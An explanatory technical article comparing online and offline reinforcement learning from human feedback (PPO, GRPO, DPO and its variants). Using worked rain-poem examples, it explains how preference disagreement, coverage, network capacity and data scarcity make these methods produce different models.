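# Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback When Preferences Are Subjective and People Disagree

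## What are online and offline learning from human feedback, and how do PPO and DPO work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates text by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Neither stage shows the model which of two acceptable answers people prefer. In RLHF, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they choose.

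In online methods, the model writes new answers during training and a separate scoring model grades them. The best known is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). In offline methods, the model trains on a fixed set of answers that people have already compared, without writing new ones. The standard example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Xu, Fu and colleagues noted that PPO had been used to train ChatGPT and Claude, while DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024).

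A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a poem can only be judged by people's preferences, which differ.

### From two opinions to a reward model

Suppose someone asks the model for a four-line poem about rain. The model writes two, one light and rhymed, the other spare and unrhymed. Ines prefers the rhymed poem and Tom prefers the unrhymed one. Each judgement makes one preference pair, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ ("win") and a rejected response $y_l$ ("lose"). Their two pairs contain the same text with opposite labels.

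To get from choices to numbers, PPO and DPO both normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a single score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is a logistic function of the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

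Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. DPO depends on the fact that only this difference matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. As Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe it, the reward model is itself a language model with a new final layer, which turns the network's representation of the whole prompt and response into one number. Training minimises

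$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the preference pairs. The loss is near zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order goes wrong. For the two rain poems, a gap of 1 in favour of rhyme gives a loss of 0.31 on Ines's label and 1.31 on Tom's, 1.63 together. A gap of zero gives 0.69 on each, 1.39 together, and no other gap does better. Training therefore pulls the two scores level, since one score averages over people.

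Raters could also give each poem a mark out of ten. Xiao and Zhu warn that fitting such marks works badly when different raters mark similar responses inconsistently. Comparisons avoid part of the problem because it no longer matters if Ines marks generously and Tom harshly, but their difference in taste still affects which poem each prefers.

The reward model learns from pairs of responses, but once trained, it scores one response at a time. This makes it useful for PPO, which requires scores for text that no rater has read.

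### The objective that both methods share

In this setting a language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. PPO and DPO both aim at the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The left-hand term is the reward that the policy's own responses earn on average. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training starts, and the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient β sets the price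 of moving.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy would drift towards text that the model scores unreliably. Second, the penalty keeps the policy from narrowing its output to a few high-scoring answers. This variety is important when the policy writes poems.

### One step of PPO

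A PPO step begins by sampling responses from the current policy to a batch of prompts, say one new rain poem among several hundred other texts. These responses are on-policy data because they come from the model as it is now, and they reflect its current habits and faults.

The reward model then scores each response. The usual practice, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is to subtract the KL penalty from that score, so that PPO maximises

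$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

If the new poem scores 1.4 and its log probability is 3 higher under the policy than under the reference model, then with β at 0.1 the reward after the penalty is 1.4 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.1.

A reward of 1.1 means little until one knows what was to be expected. Another network, the value function $V$, estimates from the prompt and the tokens so far how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happened and what $V$ predicted is the advantage. In its simplest form, for the token at position $t$,

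$$\hat{A}_t = (\text{reward received from } t \text{ onwards}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text up to that point. If $V$ predicted 0.8 at the start of the poem, the opening token has an advantage of 0.3. Implementations often use a smoother version that Schulman and colleagues also describe. It looks at how the prediction changes from one token to the next, $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up these changes with weights that fade with distance (leaving out the usual discount on later rewards). Either way, one number at the end of a poem becomes a signal for every token in it.

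Then comes the update. The naive course would be to raise the probability of every token with a positive advantage and lower the rest, as far as the optimiser will go. PPO limits the movement. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

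with ε at, for instance, 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it and has a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing, so the gradient vanishes there. With a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.08. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes it back. This allows several rounds of updates on one batch before the policy has to write a new one, and then the cycle starts again.

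Clipping matters a good deal, at least in simulated robot control. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven such tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty used instead averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. These were small networks learning to run and balance, so the results support the mechanism in general but don't show how much each setting matters for text.

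The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip keeps each step short by comparing the policy with its own state a few updates earlier. The KL penalty limits the total change by comparing the policy with the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. A full PPO setup holds four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops PPO's value function. Instead, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the advantage of a response as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four rain poems with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and every token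 in a poem gets that poem's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but usually moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term in the objective, as in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### DPO: the same goal without sampling

DPO starts from the observation that the shared objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by β and changing its sign turns the problem into minimising

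$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big]$$

The last two terms are the logarithm of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, up to sign. This would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing by the sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

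$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

β decides how sharply. If the reference model could write only the two rain poems, each half the time, and the rhymed one scored a point higher, the optimal policy would write it 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and practically always at β = 0.1.

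The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every response the model could possibly write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are $50{,}000^{30}$ texts of thirty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome sum is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that gap $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels:

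$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the chance of a human choice, written entirely in terms of two language models. It remains to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stands and fit it to the observed choices, just as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss for one pair is

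$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent every reward function compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, up to shifts that depend only on the prompt and don't affect preferences. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

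Some invented numbers make the loss concrete. Take Ines's label, which prefers the rhymed poem, and set β to 0.1. (Real poems have vastly smaller probabilities, but the loss uses only ratios.)

| Poem | Reference model | Policy | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed (preferred) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| Unrhymed (rejected) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.069 |

The gap in implicit reward is 0.110, so the predicted preference is σ(0.110) = 0.527 and the loss is −log 0.527 = 0.640. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the loss on any pair is log 2 = 0.693. The odds of the rhymed poem against the unrhymed one have tripled since then, but the loss has barely fallen because β is small. Those odds must grow to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times their starting value before the predicted preference reaches 73%. With β at 0.5, the same probabilities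 would already give a predicted preference of 63% and a loss of 0.456.

Each gradient step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales the step according to how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. The weight is 0.473 here, but it would be close to zero for a pair that the policy already separates clearly and close to one for a pair in badly wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text can degenerate.

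A DPO run therefore looks like ordinary supervised training. It needs a file of preference pairs, the policy and the reference model. Ideally, the reference model generated the responses in the file. If they come from a public dataset generated by another model, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, to narrow the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

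The derivation describes only the optimum, and real training uses a finite set of pairs and stops short of it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem guarantees that a given fall in the DPO loss comes with a rise in expected reward. PPO and DPO can and do reach different models from the same objective and the same pairs.

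### Three choices inside "PPO versus DPO"

Comparisons of PPO and DPO usually refer to the textbook versions, which differ in where responses come from, whether there is a separate reward model, and which loss is used. Textbook PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with a separate reward model, and optimizes a clipped policy-gradient objective. Textbook DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses collected before training, without a separate reward model. These choices can also be combined in other ways.

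The DPO loss works on any pair of responses, regardless of their source. A developer can therefore generate new responses with the policy, score them with a reward model, and use the scores to form pairs for DPO training. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for everyday requests from WildChat, a collection of a million user conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, they sampled several responses from the model, scored them with an off-the-shelf reward model, and used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

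Their experiments also show that online and offline learning are the ends of a scale, set by the number *s* of training updates between each time the model that writes the responses receives the newest weights. At *s* = 1, the current policy writes every batch, which is online DPO. At *s* = ∞, the starting model writes all the responses before training begins, which is offline DPO. Values in between give semi-online DPO, which they ran at *s* = 5 and 10 on open-ended requests and at *s* = 10 and 100 on mathematics. Iterative DPO, an older and coarser version of the same idea, trains the model on the full dataset, has the new model write a fresh set of responses, and repeats.

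| Method | Who writes the training responses | Separate reward model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy, or its state a few updates ago | Yes, unless a program can check answers | Clipped objective with a value function |
| GRPO | Current policy, in groups per prompt | Yes, with the same exception | Clipped objective with the group as baseline |
| Offline DPO | Starting model or another model, before training | Not needed | DPO loss |
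| Iterative DPO | Model from the previous round | Usually, to label new pairs | DPO loss |
| Semi-online DPO | Copy of the policy a few updates old | Usually, to label new pairs | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Current policy at every step | Usually, to label new pairs | DPO loss |

Offline training can also involve a separate reward model. In the Meta experiments, offline DPO learned from pairs that the reward model had labelled. When PPO makes several updates on one batch, the later updates use responses from a slightly older version of the model, and PPO uses the ratio $\rho_t$ to correct for this.

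If PPO outperforms offline DPO, the cause could be the fresh responses, the reward model or the loss, and the result alone doesn't show which. Much of the literature on "PPO versus DPO" has this problem because it compares methods that differ in several of these ways at once. Comparing offline and online DPO with the same reward model changes only the source of the responses. Comparing online DPO and GRPO with the same response source and reward model mainly tests the loss.

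"Online" describes the responses, not the human judgements, which in the usual pipeline are as fixed for PPO as for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe the reward model of standard RLHF as the product of "a static dataset of comparisons". Once the reward model is trained, PPO may generate a million new poems without any person reading one. Xiao and Zhu say that online methods learn from real-time feedback, which is true, but that feedback is the reward model's prediction of what the original raters would have preferred. In the older theory of dueling bandits, preference labels do arrive during learning. Language-model developers can do something similar with either loss by going back to raters between rounds.

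PPO and offline DPO may well start from the same few thousand opinions about poems. PPO uses a reward model trained on those opinions to score new text. Offline DPO trains the policy only on the text that the raters saw, so its effect on other text depends on how the policy generalises.

### What makes a request subjective

Researchers commonly sort tasks by whether a program can check the answer. Lanchantin and colleagues class instruction following as non-verifiable because it has no unique reference answer. This distinction is useful to engineers, but a task can be non-verifiable without being subjective. For example, a summary of a legal contract has no unique correct wording, but two competent lawyers would mostly agree on which of two summaries had left out a clause. The same team also suspect that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two standard benchmarks for open-ended helpfulness, contain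 mathematics and coding questions. If they do, a higher score on them is only partly evidence about matters of taste.

Here, a request is subjective when several different responses are good and people consistently differ in which they prefer. Tom will still prefer the unrhymed poem tomorrow, and he can say why. The qualities people value also often conflict, so even someone with settled tastes has to weigh them. For example, making a poem more surprising can make it less clear, and making advice kinder can make it less blunt.

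Raters for the SafeRLHF dataset judged separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was safer, and marked each response as safe or unsafe. Standard PPO and DPO need one winner per pair, so Xu and colleagues picked the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it is also a value judgement about how to trade off helpfulness and safety, made by the researchers who built the training set rather than by the raters.

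Stable disagreement differs from labelling noise, which comes from raters who are tired or hurried or who misread the task. The Bradley–Terry model cannot separate the two, because it assumes one true score per response and treats every departure from the predicted order as chance. For example, two crowds might judge the rain poems. In the first, 60% of the people love rhyme, 40% dislike it, and everyone answers consistently. In the second, everyone slightly prefers the rhymed poem but judges so carelessly that 40% of the answers are wrong. The rhymed poem gets 60% of the votes in both crowds, so a reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 from either one, and DPO learns the same implicit reward.

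But the two crowds need different remedies. In the careless crowd there is a right answer, and collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to choose it. A majority vote among nine people picks the rhymed poem 73% of the time, and among 101 people about 98% of the time. In the divided crowd, more votes only give a more precise estimate of the 60%, and the other 40% still get a poem they dislike.

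Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two crowds. Members of the divided crowd would give the same answer each time, while the careless raters would repeat their answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Real raters have differing views and also make careless choices, so it is useful to measure how much of the disagreement remains when the same people answer again. But PPO's reward model and DPO both train on triples of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. These don't record who made each choice, so nobody can calculate that figure from them afterwards.

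## Why do two methods with the same objective produce different models?

PPO and offline DPO would produce the same policy if comparisons were unlimited, training always found the exact optimum, and the networks could represent both the raters' true reward and the best policy for it. Real training meets none of these conditions. PPO tends to do better when comparisons are scarce or the policy network is too small, while DPO does better when the reward model is too weak. Both methods have trouble with responses missing from the data.

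### Where the two methods agree

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the score, so a reward function that minimises the reward-model loss corresponds to a policy that minimises the DPO loss.

In the earlier example of the divided crowd, the 60–40 vote for rhyme gives a reward gap of 0.41. If the reference model writes each poem half the time and β is 0.1, PPO's optimal policy favours rhyme by odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. DPO minimises its loss when the implicit rewards differ by 0.41, which requires the same odds. Both policies therefore write the rhymed poem 98% of the time.

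*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that both methods reach the best possible policy with unlimited comparisons and sufficiently expressive networks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods return the same policy, however few comparisons they have, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the policy class contains the optimum, and both training runs find it. The shared policy may still be poor when there are few comparisons.

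Disagreement among raters is not enough to separate the methods either. Swamy and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model unreasonable for pooled raters, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO does without it. Treating preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, they find that DPO's optimum is

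$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In an idealised setting, DPO and RLHF make the same error about a group's preferences when the Bradley–Terry model fails. A reward model fitted to the same pairs as DPO would learn the score $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, and PPO would then optimise towards the same policy as DPO. Some researchers conclude instead that the two methods may converge to very different policies when the Bradley–Terry model fails.

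Swamy and colleagues argue that, if the two methods are equivalent, PPO's extra stage is at best unnecessary. A reward model can only lose information that the original pairs contained, and the responses that a policy samples during training add no new human judgements. Yet online methods usually perform better in direct comparisons, so one of the idealised conditions behind the equivalence must fail in a way that affects the results.

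### A response that nobody rated

Xu and colleagues constructed a small example, with three possible responses and one preference pair, in which the two methods produce different models. The responses could be the rhymed poem, the unrhymed poem and a recipe for soup. The reference model writes each poem half the time and never writes the recipe, and the only rater prefers the rhymed poem.

| | Rhymed poem | Unrhymed poem | Soup recipe |
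|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy writes the rhymed poem with probability $a$ and the unrhymed one with probability $b$, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The recipe's probability doesn't appear in the loss. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so a policy can fit the data perfectly and still write the recipe nine times in ten. Before training reaches the minimum, policies with very different recipe probabilities can also have the same loss. With β at 0.1, the policies (0.9, 0.009, 0.091) and (0.1, 0.001, 0.899) both have a loss of 0.489, because in each the rhymed poem is a hundred times as likely as the unrhymed one.

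PPO's optimal policy cannot produce the recipe, because it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, and the recipe's reference probability is zero. This offers little protection in practice, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no response has a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the reference model instead writes the recipe 1% of the time and each poem 49.5%. If a reward model scored the recipe 0.61 above the rhymed poem, PPO with β = 0.1 would now produce a model that writes the recipe about 90% of the time. The reward model has never seen a rating of the recipe, so its training doesn't rule out that score. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models misjudge unseen responses like this. They prove that DPO's possible solutions include all of PPO's and some others, but the additional solutions in their theorem come from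 responses that the reference model can never produce. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the two methods equivalent when only policies that are optimal for some reward function are considered, which excludes the recipe-writing policy in the table.

PPO still has an advantage because it trains on samples from its own policy. If that policy starts writing recipes, they appear in its training batches, where the reward model scores them and the KL penalty applies to them. Offline DPO never samples from its policy, so the recipes never enter its loss. Xu and colleagues tested this using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses, with preference pairs that covered only some of the 64 combinations. DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23.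 The reward model also overrated unseen responses, but the KL penalty limited the effect on PPO's policy. The problem can therefore occur even when the reference probability is above zero, although this experiment was far simpler than ordinary text generation.

Pan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They state as a theorem that a gradient descent step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response absent from the data. Taken literally, that cannot hold in general, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a policy gives the preferred, rejected and unrated responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A training step raises the logit of the preferred response (its raw score before normalisation) by 1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. The unrated response keeps its logit, but its probability rises to 0.15, because the rejected response loses more probability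 than the preferred one gains. Starting from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same step would lower the unrated response's probability to 0.14.

It still follows from the theorem that DPO has no direct signal for telling an excellent poem from a soup recipe when neither has been rated, and the probability of either can drift as a side effect of training on other responses. In a real network, training also changes the probability of texts that resemble the rated ones, which can make a good unrated poem more or less likely.

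Chen and colleagues fix the loss by adding a term that rewards the policy for keeping probability on responses from a chosen baseline distribution. If the baseline in the example is the rhymed poem, the added penalty is proportional to $-\log a$, which is 2.30 for the policy that mostly writes recipes and zero for PPO's policy, so the two no longer tie. Theorists call this pessimism, since it treats responses outside the data as probably bad. That is sensible for soup recipes, but it also penalizes a poem in a style that nobody rated. When new labels are available during training, Chen and colleagues use the opposite principle, optimism, and encourage the policy to try unexplored responses.

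### How fresh comparisons improve coverage

Coverage is how well the training responses include the kinds of response a good policy would give. If the reference model almost always writes rhymed poems and the best policy would write free verse in several styles, pairs sampled from the reference model will rarely compare two of those styles. Most labels will instead compare rhymed poems.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how coverage changes during training. They describe each response by a list of features and measure poor coverage with a coefficient $C$, which is large when the best policy's responses vary in ways that the sampling model's responses seldom do. In their version of online DPO, an annotator labels each new batch of pairs. They prove that if the batches are large enough, each update brings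 the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

To get within a distance ε of the target parameters, an offline learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs in the worst case. The online learner needs batches of about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C$ pairs, whichever is larger, and about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $R$ limits how far the target may lie from the reference model. In one of the worst cases in the proof, $C$ grows like $e^R$. With $R$ at 10, that makes $C$ about 22,000. For ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and the number of features, the offline learner needs 2.2 million pairs and the online learner about 110,000 in five rounds.

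The offline limit applies to every method that learns from a fixed set of pairs sampled from the reference model, including PPO run against a reward model fitted to those pairs. The online learner in the theorem gets new labels in every round, and Kim and colleagues assume that these follow the true preferences exactly. They note that with an inexact annotator, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead. So the result supports collecting new labels from raters between rounds, with either loss, and doesn't favour PPO in particular. It also depends on the Bradley–Terry model and on a simple class of policies that contains the target.

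Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid many of the rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they choose in advance so that the compared responses differ along every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and $C$ no longer affects the number of pairs. Their current method for finding that distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt, so it isn't yet practical for open-ended writing.

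### When a network cannot represent the answer

More data doesn't help a network that cannot represent the right function. Shi and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, then study what happens when the reward model, the policy or both have this limitation. They judge the result by the shared objective from the previous section, calculated with the true reward. In the table below, "PPO" stands for RLHF with an ideal optimiser in its second stage.

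| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | PPO at least as good | Depends on the two models |

PPO has the advantage when the policy is weak, because the two methods choose differently among imperfect policies. Suppose three poems have true rewards of 2, 0 and −2, the reference model writes each a third of the time, and β is 1. The best policy would write them with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose also that the network is so weak that it can represent only two policies, neither of them the best one.

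| Available policy | Probabilities of the three poems | DPO loss, averaged over the three pairs | True reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

DPO selects the second policy because it has the lower DPO loss. PPO, with an accurate reward model, selects the first, which does better on the objective both methods are meant to optimize. The first policy does not distinguish the middling poem from the bad one. DPO's loss counts that comparison as much as any other, but the mistake has little effect in use because the policy rarely writes either poem. Shi and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind can remain when DPO is trained online, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss closer to the true objective.

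When the reward model is weak and the policy is strong, DPO has the advantage instead. PPO optimises a distorted score, while DPO can fit the comparisons directly and reach the best policy.

If both networks are too weak but can express the same set of reward functions, PPO and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. In the remaining cases, either method may do better. Shi and colleagues compare the methods by the quality of their reward functions. PPO produces the best available policy for the reward model, and DPO's policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the method with the better reward function tends to produce the better policy.

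For language models, there is reason to think the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it needs to know what each token is worth given what is likely to follow. Shi and colleagues write this worth as $q$. At the last token, $q$ is the reward itself. At any earlier token $y_t$,

$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{q(s)/\beta}\big]$$

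where $s$ is the next token. The value of a word thus depends on everything the reference model might write after it. A reward model can mark down a rhymed poem because one of its lines fails to rhyme. The policy has to avoid ending an earlier line on "silver", because hardly any rhyme for it exists. Shi and colleagues cite this difference to explain how a reward model with 6 billion parameters could serve to train a policy with 175 billion.

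Their experiments match the table. They used GPT-2-large, an older model with 774 million parameters, and took an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. PPO-style training did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last block and the output layer of the reward model. It also did better under both restrictions, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The experiments show that the mechanism works outside the proofs. But they used a single scorer, so they didn't test disagreement between people, and the four cases all assume that one true reward exists. Ines and Tom have different true rewards, so a network of any size that gives one score per poem will be wrong about at least one of them.

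### When comparisons are few

Even if both networks are large enough, the two methods may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues prove this for a deliberately simple task in which each response has two tokens. Each token has $d$ features, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The second token adds a known, simple reward that depends on the first token.

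When the reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features, a reward model only has to learn those $k$. DPO's policy has to choose the first token before the second is written, so it must learn the first token's own reward plus the value of what the reference model tends to write next. That value can depend on all $d$ features, so what DPO has to learn may not be sparse even though the reward is.

With $n$ preference pairs, the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is then

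$$\text{reward model: at most about } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least about } \frac{d}{n}$$

Here are some sample values for $d$ = 1,000 features and $n$ = 1,000,000 pairs, leaving out constants.

| Features that matter ($k$) | Reward model, $k \log d / n$ | DPO, $d/n$ | DPO error relative to reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 0.00007 | 0.001 | 14 times |
| 50 (5%) | 0.00035 | 0.001 | 2.9 times |
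| 75 (7.5%) | 0.00052 | 0.001 | 1.9 times |
| 200 (20%) | 0.00138 | 0.001 | No advantage |

Shi and colleagues cite measurements on a real reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough. With a thousand features, that would make DPO's error roughly two to three and a half times as large, a useful but not enormous difference.

The theorem's rate of $k \log d / n$ also applies only to an estimator that uses just $k$ features, and searching for the best such set soon becomes impractical. For the efficient alternative, which penalises the total size of the weights, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. At $k$ = 50 that bound is 0.019, well above DPO's 0.001. The efficient estimator may do much better than its bound, but at these sample sizes the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO. Using smaller samples wouldn't fix this, because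 the lower bound on DPO's error holds only once $n$ is on the order of $d^2$, which is why the table uses a million pairs.

The experimental evidence is more direct. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, for both overall quality and safety labels.

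One person's taste may be sparse even when a group's is not. Shi and colleagues point out that a few factors often decide which phone or film a person prefers, and the same may be true of Ines and poems. But if twenty raters each care about ten features and no two share any, their pooled preferences can depend on 200 features. The last row of the table shows this case, in which reward learning no longer has an advantage.

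### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues offer a broader version of the same idea. They trained Pythia models, which are open language models, to write short summaries using offline and online DPO. Both versions used the same loss, starting model and human comparisons, and differed only in the source of the responses. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model of the same size ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The equivalence result implies that both versions should perform equally well, but the online version performed better.

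They then tested several explanations for the gap. Better control by the KL penalty could not explain all of it, since both versions used the same regularisation. Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples merely made optimisation easier. They also replaced the varied human data with a narrow set of pairs, all written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o, and an online round still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but argue that it cannot explain all of it.

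An ordinary reward model consistently predicted held-out preferences better than the same network did when its score had to be a sum of token log probabilities, as in DPO. It was also better at picking the best of several new summaries.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a generation–verification gap, which means that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. A completed Sudoku, for example, is quicker to check than to solve. If a fairly simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a network can learn that rule from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write good summaries token by token. The online stage then uses the rule to train the model to write, which takes computation but no further human judgements. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies that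 fit the preference pairs.

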